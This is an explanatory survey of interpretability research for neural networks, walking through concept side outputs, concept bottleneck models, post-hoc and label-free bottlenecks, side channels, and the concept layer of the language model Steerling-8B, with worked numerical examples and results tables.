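| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Both sets of weights fit the training examples perfectly, but only the true weights give the correct output of 3 for x = 4. If the training data also include the correct hidden values, 1, 4 and 7, the wrong weights have a squared error of 1² + 3² + 5² = 35 and training will reject them. (The paper lists hidden values of 0, 0 and 1, which neither set of weights produces, but the argument works with the correct values.)

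The hidden labels determine w₁ and b₁ but don't rule out every wrong solution. The weights (3, 1, −2, −20) also give hidden values of 1, 4 and 7 and outputs of 0, and these weights too fail at x = 4.

Li, Zia and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Suppose 100 equally likely solutions fit the training data, and 20 of them also work on new data. Training then has a 20% chance of finding one that works. If the concept labels rule out 50 of the 80 solutions that don't work and none of those that do, the chance rises to 20 out of 50, or 40%. The assumption that all solutions are equally likely is doubtful, and the researchers acknowledge that it seems to conflict with how well ordinary networks trained on large datasets perform.

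### Where to attach each head

The argument also implies that a concept head must be attached earlier than the final head to affect the network. Li, Zia and colleagues define an intermediate concept as a fact that follows from the final answer, as "container" follows from "cup". A concept head attached at the same depth as the final head, or later, can therefore compute "container" from "cup" without requiring any change to the network.

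A "curved beak" head on the last hidden layer of a bird classifier could simply infer the beak shape from the species. Moving the head to an earlier layer makes this harder, but it may still be possible because early layers may already contain other signs of the species.

The researchers tested where to place output heads using CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They added the group as an extra label in a 20-layer network.

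| Extra label | Error on the 100 classes |
|---|---|
| None | 23.31% |
| Group, predicted at the last layer | 23.26% |
| Group, predicted at layer 16 | 22.46% |
| Random group for each training image | 27.53% |

As expected, the extra label made almost no difference at the last layer and helped somewhat at layer 16. The random groups made the network much worse, so the benefit depends on what the label means, not just on having an extra loss.

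The differences were larger for car keypoints. The next table gives the share of keypoints located accurately in real photographs. The 3D figures cover only fully visible cars.

| Placement of the four heads | Keypoints in the photograph | Keypoints in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| All on the last layer | 80.6% | 92.9% |
| Direction, visibility, 3D, photograph | 85.0% | 95.3% |
| The same, with visibility and 3D swapped | 84.5% | 94.2% |
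| Reverse order | 25.6% | 54.8% |

The reverse order performed very poorly, but this is weak evidence that the logical order matters. Reversing the order makes the network predict positions in the photograph, the hardest task, from its shallowest head, which has fewer layers to work with. Swapping visibility and 3D is a fairer test, and it reduced performance by only 0.5 to 1.1 points.

Li, Zia and colleagues also trained the side outputs on the final label instead of the intermediate facts, as in a deeply-supervised net. On fully visible cars, this network found 45.2% of the keypoints in the photograph, compared with 88.4% for a network with no side outputs and 93.1% for the network trained on intermediate facts. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that making a network predict the final answer too early in its layers damages the features that later layers need.

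### FLINT: an interpreter that learns with the network

All these concept heads need concept labels, which are often expensive. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) proposes FLINT, which learns concepts without such labels. It trains two networks together, a predictor and an interpreter. The predictor is an ordinary image classifier. The interpreter takes input from one or two of the predictor's later hidden layers, computes between 24 and 36 scores called attributes, and makes its own prediction from weighted sums of them.

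The total loss has four parts:

L = prediction error + a · disagreement + b · redrawing error + c · clutter,

where a, b and c are weights. The disagreement term compares the interpreter's prediction with the predictor's. For the redrawing error, a decoder tries to reproduce the image from the attributes, which encourages them to describe visible patterns. The clutter term is low when each image activates only a few attributes but different images activate different ones. Without it, the interpreter could simply use one attribute per class, which would explain nothing. All four parts influence the hidden layers that the two networks share.

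To explain a prediction, FLINT multiplies each attribute by its weight for the predicted class, then divides each product by the largest one. If three attributes have values of 2, 0.5 and 0, and their weights for "sandal" are 1.5, −2 and 3, the products are 3, −1 and 0. Dividing by 3 gives relevance scores of 1, −0.33 and 0. The last attribute has the largest weight but is irrelevant here because it isn't active.

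The attributes have no names, so people have to work out what they mean. Parekh and colleagues look at the three training images of a class that activate an attribute most, along with versions altered to activate it even more. One attribute appeared to detect the thin diagonal heel of a sandal, and another the long sleeves of pullovers, coats and shirts. In a survey, 20 people agreed with 77.5% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.7% of the deliberately wrong ones. The researchers had chosen the ten attributes and written the descriptions, so the survey doesn't show that people would write the same descriptions on their own.

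| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, FLINT predictor | Accuracy, FLINT interpreter | How often the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 90.4% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Small photographs | 84.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 93.2% |
| Sketches | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 90.8% |

Training with FLINT's interpreter barely reduced the predictor's accuracy. Parekh and colleagues measured fidelity, the rate at which the interpreter and predictor agree, and found it was higher than for two methods that explain a classifier without looking at its hidden layers. They note that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since FLINT has access to those layers.

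High fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness. On the sketches, the predictor and interpreter were almost equally accurate but gave different answers about 9% of the time, and in those cases the attributes explain an answer that the predictor didn't give. Even when the two agree, they may reach the answer in different ways, because they process the shared layers differently. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it impossible to guarantee complete faithfulness. They point out that one could discard the last part of the predictor and use the interpreter as the classifier. This would reduce accuracy from 90.5% to 86.8% on the clothing pictures, but by at most 0.6 points on the other datasets.

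### Recent uses

*Deeply-Supervised Nets* won a Test of Time Award in 2025 from AISTATS, the conference that published it ten years earlier. UC San Diego (2025) credits the method with making deep networks much easier to train. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) list interpretable features among the challenges that deep networks faced in 2013 in their slides for the award, *Beyond the Final Layer*.

Some current language models use the same idea. The looped model Ouro is trained with the output head applied at the end of every loop, much as a deeply-supervised net has a classifier at every layer. Wang and Reid found that the logit lens works well only at the ends of Ouro's loops. This fits the view that training a layer with a head makes the layer readable through that head. It also suggests that the effect may not extend far beyond where the head is applied.

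*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) extends the idea to decoders that write sentences. It trains a language model specifically to make its activations easier to decode.

### Why correcting a side output has no effect

Editing the value of a side output can't change the final prediction, because the final prediction isn't computed from it. If the car network of Li, Zia and colleagues reports that a right-facing car faces left, a person can correct the direction, but the predicted keypoints will stay the same. However, the heads share hidden layers, so when the direction is wrong, the keypoints may well be wrong too.

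Changing the hidden layer instead of the report may not change the final output either. Joint training only requires the layer to contain the concept, and later layers may not use it. The network that added three numbers, for example, didn't use a value that a probe could read perfectly.

In the toy network with one hidden unit, by contrast, changing the hidden value changes the output, because the second layer has no other input. For x = 4, the true weights give a hidden value of 10 and an output of 3. Changing the hidden value to 7 changes the output to 0. The hidden labels train the unit itself, whereas the car network's heads are outside the main path.

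In their review, Li, Wang and colleagues distinguish designs that feed side outputs back into the network from those in which side outputs only contribute to the loss. If the later layers receive the reported direction of the car as an additional input, correcting it can change the keypoints. But these layers also still receive the original activation vector, which acts as a side channel, so the correction may still have no effect.

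## Making the prediction pass through named concepts, and what it costs in accuracy

The later layers of a concept bottleneck receive only the concept scores, so correcting a score, unlike correcting a side output, can change the final prediction. But those layers also lose any information the concepts leave out. Researchers built such models for faces and animals as early as 2009, but Koh and colleagues recount that ordinary neural networks soon overtook them, which left the impression that readable concepts reduce accuracy.

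### Three ways to train the two halves

In Koh and colleagues' design, the bottleneck layer has k units, one for each of k concepts. As before, g is the network up to that layer, f is the rest, and T and C are the task loss and the concept loss. C now sums the errors in all k concept scores. Every training example needs an input x, the true concept values c and the correct answer y.

| Training | g minimises | f minimises |
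|---|---|---|
| Independent | C(g(x), c) | T(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | C(g(x), c) | T(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | T(f(g(x)), y) + λ · C(g(x), c) | The same sum, together with g |

With independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In use, f receives g's scores instead, which contain mistakes that were absent from f's training data. Sequential training avoids this mismatch, so f can learn to give less weight to concepts that g often gets wrong. Joint training also trains g on the final answer, so a concept score may move away from its label if that improves the answer. The weight λ limits this movement. With λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence and the network is an ordinary one, while a very large λ brings joint training close to sequential training.

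### Knee x-rays and birds

The x-ray dataset has 36,369 images of knees from 4,172 patients who had arthritis or were at risk of it. The network predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3. The concepts are ten features that radiologists also graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee. Radiologists use these features to decide the severity grade, so the concepts nearly determine it. Koh and colleagues left out another eight features, which were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays and made the grade predictions worse when included. One weakness is that radiologists assessed most of the features only in patients who had clear arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero for everyone else.

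The bird dataset, CUB, came with 312 yes/no attributes for each photograph. Crowdworkers without special knowledge of birds supplied them, and some called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned up these labels by majority vote within each species. If a species has 60 photographs and crowdworkers marked a curved beak in 33 of them, all 60 get the label "curved beak". They kept only the 112 attributes that were true of at least ten species. The vote removes a lot of noise, but it also erases differences between males and females or young and adult birds, and it gives photographs labels for body parts they don't show.

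### What the bottleneck cost

The table compares the three bottlenecks with a standard network of the same shape, trained without concept labels, and with a multi-task network that predicts the concepts as side outputs.

| Model | X-rays: typical error in the grade (RMSE) | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
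| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Multi-task network | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential and joint versions did slightly better than the standard network. Both also needed less data. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the x-rays did about as well as the standard network trained on all of them.

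On the bird data, the independent and sequential bottlenecks made over a third more mistakes than the standard network, though Koh and colleagues call the results comparable. Joint training closed most of the gap. The multi-task network was the most accurate of all, so the concept labels helped, and the loss of accuracy came from forcing the prediction through the concepts.

Missing concepts are probably not the main cause of the lost accuracy. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) treats the 112 concepts as a complete description of the species. But the sequential bottleneck got 3.4% of concepts wrong, or about four per photograph, which can be enough to confuse two similar species.

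A bottleneck can also protect against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted birds from photographs onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own kind of background in training, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. This is likely because many species share a concept like "black wings", so g is trained on it against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The benefit depends on the choice of concepts, and a concept like "near water" would presumably have increased the error.

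### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a much simplified x-ray bottleneck computes

grade = 0.2 + 0.5 · narrowing + 0.6 · spur,

and g gives an x-ray a score of 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs. The predicted grade is 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.9. A radiologist looks at the picture, decides that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, and changes the 2 to 0. Running f again gives a grade of 0.7.

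Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing g's scores with the radiologists' values from the dataset, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting all ten moved the independent bottleneck from the least accurate of the three to the most accurate. This makes sense because only its f was trained on true concept values.

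Corrections can also make predictions worse. Joint training with a small λ does little to keep g's scores on the same scale as the labels. For example, g might output spur scores at a fifth of their true value, while f compensates with a weight of 3 instead of 0.6. For a knee with a spur value of 2, g should then output 0.4. If it outputs 0.3, the spur adds 0.9 to the grade instead of 1.2, which is a small error. But if the radiologist enters the correct value of 2, the spur adds 6, on a scale that ends at 3. The effect in the real experiment was milder. With λ = 0.01, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error on the x-rays, even though the model's final predictions had been accurate.

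Replacing the x-ray model's three-layer f with a single linear layer made corrections less effective, although accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this.

Concept scores are harder to correct for birds, because f receives each score before σ turns it into a probability, and no single score means "true". Koh and colleagues used a value near the top of the range seen in training for "true" and one near the bottom for "false". They also corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour scores. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. Feeding f the probabilities instead made corrections work better but raised the error before correction from 0.199 to 0.224. These results are somewhat optimistic, because they simulated an expert who never makes a mistake and assumed that every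 bird has the typical features of its species.

An intervention of this kind changes a number inside the network and does not show how treatment would affect the knee. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting a swelling score may improve the prediction even though treating the swelling might do nothing for the arthritis.

### A map of the retina as the exposed layer

The exposed layer can be a picture instead of a list of scores. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently a patient needs treatment. One network converts the scan into a tissue map, which gives every point one of 15 labels for anatomy, signs of disease or faults in the image. A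 second network receives only this map and chooses between four levels of urgency. The training was sequential, meaning the second network learned from maps the first had produced.

Labelling every point of a scan by hand would take too long, so the team labelled only about 3 of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans. This was enough to train the mapping network. The second network learned from 14,884 scans with known outcomes.

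On 997 new patients, the system made the wrong recommendation 5.5% of the time. The two best of eight human experts were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time when they saw only the scan. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from the scan to the recommendation, and it was also wrong 5.5% of the time, so using the map did not reduce accuracy.

The map also made the system easier to repair. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rose to 46.6%. The maps showed that this happened because the mapping network had labeled the scans' unfamiliar texture as extra layers of the retina. The team retrained the mapping network with 152 scans from the new machine and did not change the second network. The error fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients. A network without a readable middle layer would probably have needed new scans with known outcomes, which are harder to collect.

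The system runs five copies of the mapping network, and a doctor can see where their maps disagree, which usually means the scan itself is ambiguous. But each map allows only one label per point and can't show degree, such as how inflamed the tissue is. De Fauw and colleagues warn that for other diseases the map might not contain everything needed for a diagnosis.

### When the concepts do not determine the answer

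Two species of gull might differ only in leg colour and have the same value for every concept on the list. If 60% of the photographs show one species and 40% the other, then even with perfect concept scores, f can do no better than always naming the more common one, which is right 60% of the time. More training data won't help, because f receives no information about leg colour. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, consider some loss of this kind inevitable in practice, because it is rarely feasible to list every concept that matters.

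Accuracy can also fall when the list is complete but f is too simple. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear f adds up weighted scores, and no choice of weights gives a high total for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but a low one for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). A larger f solves the problem, but a reader can no longer see from a few weights how each concept affects the answer.

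### A bound on how much good concepts can help

The x-ray bottlenecks did better than the standard network, and Koh and colleagues analyse a simplified case to show how this can happen. The input is d independent, normally distributed numbers with the same variance. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise of variance σC², and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance σY². The concepts' weight vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the weight vector from concepts to answer also has length one. Both models are linear regressions, and the bottleneck's two halves are trained independently.

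The excess error of a model is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n grows without limit, the bottleneck's excess error divided by the standard model's is at most

((k/d) · σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²).

In an example with 10 concepts, 100 input numbers and σY² = 1, k/d is 0.1. If the concept labels are fairly clean, with σC² = 0.1, the bound is (0.1 + 0.1)/1.1, or about 0.18, so the bottleneck has less than a fifth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, with σC² = 1, the bound is 1.1/2 = 0.55.

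The standard model estimates all 100 weights from noisy answers. The bottleneck estimates only 10 weights from those answers and learns everything else from the cleaner concept labels. It also gets more data, since the analysis uses n examples for each half of the bottleneck but only n in total for the standard model.

The bound can never exceed 1, so the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy in this setting. This follows from the assumption that the input affects the answer only through the concepts. To drop that assumption, we can let the answer also depend on something that no concept covers, enough to add 0.05 to the bottleneck's squared error. The other numbers stay the same as in the example with clean labels.

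| Training examples | Excess error, standard model | Excess error, complete concepts | Excess error, incomplete concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,100 | 0.110 | About 0.02 | About 0.07 |
| About 10,100 | 0.011 | About 0.002 | About 0.052 |

With little data, even the incomplete bottleneck performs better than the standard model. With ten times as much data, the standard model has learned what the concepts leave out, and the bottleneck is nearly five times worse.

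### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues regain accuracy by giving each concept a vector instead of a single number. For every input, the network computes one vector c⁺ for the case that the concept is present and another, c⁻, for the case that it is absent. It also computes a probability p that the concept is present, and mixes the two vectors:

p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.

If c⁺ = (4, 1), c⁻ = (0, 3) and p = 0.1, the mixture is (0.4, 2.8). If a birdwatcher sees that the beak is curved and sets p to 1, f receives (4, 1) instead. To make such corrections effective, the researchers replaced a random quarter of the probabilities with the true values during training.

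Concept embeddings were about five percentage points more accurate than a network trained without any concepts on photographs of celebrities' faces. That test used only six concepts for 256 classes, a setting in which an ordinary bottleneck loses a lot of information. On one artificial task with incomplete concepts, concept embeddings beat ordinary bottlenecks by up to 45 points. Corrections improved their accuracy on both faces and birds.

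The method makes the bottleneck harder to interpret. The user sees p, but f receives the mixed vector, which can differ between two birds with equally curved beaks. The vector could encode the length of the beak or something unrelated to beaks. A few wrong corrections did little damage, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the vector for the wrong state carries useful information about the class. This helps when experts make mistakes, but it also means that the "curved beak" vector can give f information beyond whether the beak is curved.

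### Side channels and how to limit them

Debot and Marra therefore count concept embeddings among side-channel models. More obvious side channels are a direct connection from the input to f, or a few extra units in the bottleneck with no assigned concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that such extra units made the network about as accurate as an ordinary one, but that correcting the named concepts then had little effect on its predictions.

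To measure how much a network depends on its side channel, Debot and Marra run it twice on each input, once normally and once with the side channel's values replaced by ones that don't depend on the input. Their score is the share of inputs for which the predicted class stays the same, so a low score means the network depends heavily on the side channel. Networks trained only for accuracy scored low, sometimes even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and f was flexible enough to use them. A network may therefore rely on its side channel for predictions it could have made from the concepts.

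They then add a penalty to the training loss for differences between the two runs. On the celebrity faces, a network with a linear f predicted whether a person looks young with 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed units without the penalty, but with it they belonged mostly to concepts such as grey hair, which gives a reader a much better account of the prediction.

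The loss of accuracy was larger on another task, adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts were the identities of the digits. These concepts determine the sum, but a linear f can't combine them properly. Networks with a linear f were accurate only when they depended almost wholly on the side channel, and those independent of it were very inaccurate. The side channel supplied combinations of concepts, such as "the first but not the second", that a linear f could not compute.

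### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

All the designs so far need concept labels for the training data and a new round of training. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a finished network and keep it frozen. For each concept they take 50 pairs of images with and without it, often from another dataset, and fit a linear probe, whose weights form a concept vector v. The concept score of a new image with activation vector h is

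(h · v) / (v · v).

For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 2), this gives 11/5 = 2.2. A new linear classifier then predicts the class from the concept scores alone. It is trained with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at or near zero, so that people can read it.

When the concepts are insufficient, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual, which is a linear prediction made directly from h, to the bottleneck's prediction. They fit the residual last, with everything else fixed, so a user can switch it off and see the prediction from the concepts alone.

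| Task | Original network | Bottleneck only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Birds | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |

The bird figures are lower than those of Koh and colleagues because the original network was smaller. Eight dermatology concepts were almost enough to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. With 170 general concepts such as "snow" and "stripes", accuracy on the 100 classes fell by 18 points. The residual recovers most of the loss, but it is a side channel that nobody can interpret. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added the same residual on several datasets where corrections to a post-hoc bottleneck had worked poorly. Accuracy rose slightly, but the corrections worked no better.

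### Concepts from a language model

Post-hoc bottlenecks still need someone to choose the concepts and find example images. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can replace the example images. It turns pictures and phrases into vectors, and a picture's vector tends to be close to the vector of a phrase that describes it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 527 phrases from a database of common knowledge and used their CLIP vectors as concept vectors. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 0.520 to 0.600. They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of some melanomas.

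Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the whole process. Their method needs no concept labels, takes a few hours even for large datasets, and gave the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. Later systems follow much the same steps:

1. Ask a language model for concepts that help to recognise each class.
2. Remove unsuitable concepts from the list.
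3. Use CLIP or a similar model to score every training image for every remaining concept.
4. Train the concept layer to reproduce these scores, and a linear classifier to predict the class from them.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses GPT-4 to list the most important features of each class and the things most often seen around it. It then drops concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name, or never strongly present in the images. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does something similar for chest x-rays, using a version of CLIP trained on medical images, and splits each concept's scores into two clusters, "present" and "absent".

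*Language in a Bottle* (2022) compared concepts written by GPT-3 with human-written ones from WordNet and Wikipedia. GPT-3's concepts gave better results when there was only one training image per class and were less than one percentage point worse on average with more data. People also rated the quality of GPT-3's concepts higher. But asking a language model what is usually seen around a class can produce concepts like "reeds" for a heron, and a bottleneck with such a concept can classify birds by their background. Because the concept has a name, a user could notice it and remove it.

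More seriously, none of these filters checks whether the score for a particular image is right. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* tests this with computer-generated pictures from 36 classes. The pictures show objects such as a red striped square, whose true shape, colour and texture are known. The last column of the table shows the results when the trained classifier is replaced with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, which only works if each score measures the concept it is named after.

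| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, a quarter replaced at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

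The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy didn't reveal that some of the concept scores were wrong. Random errors in the labels did little harm because they cancel out in training, but the concept layer learns systematic errors. If a model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the layer's "boat" score ends up measuring water.

Another experiment in the paper used random directions in the space of activation vectors instead of concepts. With enough random directions, the classifier was nearly as accurate as with real concepts, because a set of random weighted sums can preserve all the information in a vector. For example, you can work out both a and b from 2a + b and a − b. A post-hoc bottleneck can therefore match the original network's accuracy even if its concept scores are meaningless.

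### The trade-off in 2026

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measure accuracy and the correctness of the concepts together. They use the bird photographs with all 312 attributes and the original labels for each photograph, without the majority vote. For each model they record its accuracy, its sparsity (the share of concepts it leaves unused for a given photograph) and its precision (the share of the used concepts that are correct according to the labels). Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three,

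3 / (1/accuracy + 1/sparsity + 1/precision),

which is low if any one of them is low.

| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 61.7% | 93.6% | 65.3% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 55.5% | 83.2% | 10.9% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 70.1% | 96.2% | 16.9% |
| CLIP scores, with learned selection | 76.4% | 95.6% | 18.3% |
| Scores trained on labels, with learned selection | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% |

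Panousis and Marcos propose "learned selection", in which a small trained module picks about a dozen concepts for each photograph. Clarity is 3/(1.80 + 1.20 + 9.17) = 0.25 for the post-hoc bottleneck and 0.72 for the last row. The paper reports 0.63 for the standard bottleneck, but applying its formula to the three figures in the table gives 0.71, almost the same as the best model.

The post-hoc bottleneck's precision is barely better than chance. The two birds that the paper shows as examples have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so picking concepts at random would be right about 9% of the time. But the post-hoc and label-free bottlenecks were designed for other lists of concepts, and Panousis and Marcos made both use the bird attributes so that they could check the results. Some of the supposed errors may also be mistakes by the crowdworkers.

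The most accurate model in the study classified 83.2% of the birds correctly. It used CLIP's scores and about 50 concepts per photograph, of which 15% were correct. The model with the highest Clarity was about six points less accurate, but more than half of its concepts were correct. The trade-off was similar on a set of 14,340 photographs of places, where the most accurate model reached 65.1% with 10% of its concepts correct, and the model with the highest Clarity reached 56.4% with 35% correct. The models whose concepts were more often correct also required concept labels made by people.

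Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the concepts that various models had used for 30 photographs, and asked how sure they were that the model had classified each one correctly. People's average confidence in a model had a correlation of 0.97 with its Clarity, 0.94 with its precision alone, and −0.47 with its accuracy, though with so few models the negative correlation could be chance. The study measured how much people trusted the models, and a convincing list of concepts can accompany a wrong answer.

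## Concept layers inside language models

A list of 112 concepts covers nearly everything a bird classifier needs. A language model selects each token from about 100,000, in text on any subject, and the selection may depend on the shape of a curlew's beak, the rules for business expenses, or a bracket that still needs closing. Any fixed list of concepts will leave out much of this. Labels are also harder to get. Crowdworkers could label the bird photographs, but a trillion words are too many to label by hand.

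Many concept bottlenecks for text have therefore handled narrow tasks. One project from 2025 used ChatGPT to define a few concepts for each dataset, such as sport and business for news articles. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs wanted a model that could write about anything. Their Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has about 8 billion weights and a layer with 33,732 named concepts. Nearly all published figures about it come from the company, including those below unless another source is named.

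### Drawing the concepts from documents

The company's concept library, Atlas, comes from a sample of ordinary training text.

1. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model described each chunk with 10 to 15 short tags. A chunk about Pokémon, for instance, got "fishing techniques" and "strategy mistakes".
2. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. They grouped the distinct tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters.
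3. A language model rated how well the tags in each cluster fit together, and they dropped about 17,000 clusters.
4. The language model named and described the remaining clusters. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, to which they added 126 labels for things like tone.
5. They trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label 11 billion chunks of text.

The labels are fairly noisy. Another language model rated their relevance from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Concepts assigned through the original tags averaged 3.50, but those predicted by the smaller model, which supplied Steerling's training labels, averaged 2.94.

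Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people would recognise the concepts by showing nine people lists of words that are unusually common in a concept's chunks. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated how well various names fit the words, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, while names written by other people averaged 3.50 and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The language model was therefore good at naming groups of texts. This study didn't involve Steerling, so it can't show what Steerling learned to associate with each name.

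### Splitting the vector into a sum

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in blocks of up to 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Its concept layer would work the same way in an ordinary language model. The layer sits just before the output matrix, where each token has an activation vector h of 4,096 numbers.

One head computes a score kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each named concept, and another computes a score uⱼ for each of 101,196 concepts that have no names. Every concept also has its own learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, which is as long as h. The layer writes h as

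h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε,

where the residual ε is whatever the concepts fail to account for. The score of a possible next word y is the product of h with that word's row W_y in the output matrix, so it splits up in the same way:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y.

The finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones, so a reader has at most 160 contributions and a residual to examine.

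In an example with invented numbers, a model with two-entry vectors has to complete "The curlew's beak is", and h is (3, 2).

- "Bird anatomy" has a score of 0.9 and the vector (2, 1), so it contributes (1.8, 0.9).
- "Shapes" has a score of 0.5 and the vector (1, 1), so it contributes (0.5, 0.5).
- An unnamed concept has a score of 0.8 and the vector (0.5, 0.5), so it contributes (0.4, 0.4).

These add up to (2.7, 1.8), which leaves a residual of (0.3, 0.2). The output matrix has the rows (2, 1) for "curved" and (0, 3) for "long".

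| Source (invented numbers) | Contribution to "curved" | Contribution to "long" |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird anatomy" | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| "Shapes" | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Unnamed concept | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Residual | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | 8.0 | 6.0 |

"Curved" scores 2 points higher than the other word. "Bird anatomy" accounts for 1.8 of those points and the residual for 0.2. "Shapes" adds the same amount to both words, so it doesn't affect the choice. Steerling would still list "shapes" second, because it ranks concepts only by how much they add to the chosen word's score.

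Because the residual makes up any difference, the parts always add up to the original h. Unlike a strict bottleneck, the layer therefore keeps all the information in h, and the prediction stays the same until someone edits one of the parts.

Renaming "bird anatomy" to "tax law" would also leave the sum just as exact, because the calculation uses a concept's score and vector but not its name. Whether the name is right depends on how the model learned the score and the vector.

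### Tying the names to the vectors

Madsen and colleagues trained the whole model from scratch on a weighted sum of four losses.

| Loss | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Word prediction | Predicting the hidden words correctly |
| Concept | Named scores that match the Atlas labels |
| Reconstruction | Unnamed concepts that reproduce what the correct named concepts leave over |
| Independence | Little correlation between the named and unnamed parts |

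The Atlas labels apply to whole chunks, so they don't show which word expresses a concept. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in the chunk,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pₜ is the concept's score at token t. If a chunk has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. When the label says that the concept is present, training pushes this number towards 1, and a high score at any one token is enough.

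As in other jointly trained bottlenecks, the prediction loss can pull the named scores away from their labels. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the predicted scores with the correct labels during training. To measure how much this helps in a smaller model, they had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name fit the words its vector favoured most. The average rating rose to about 3.7 when half of the scores continued to come from the labels, but stayed near 2.6 when that share fell to zero early on. The model predicted words equally well in both cases.

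Steerling scored 3.77 on the judge's scale, where 3 means that many of the words are off topic and 4 means that most of them fit. This is decent evidence that a typical name is accurate, but the score covers only the words at the top of the list, and a vector can affect many others.

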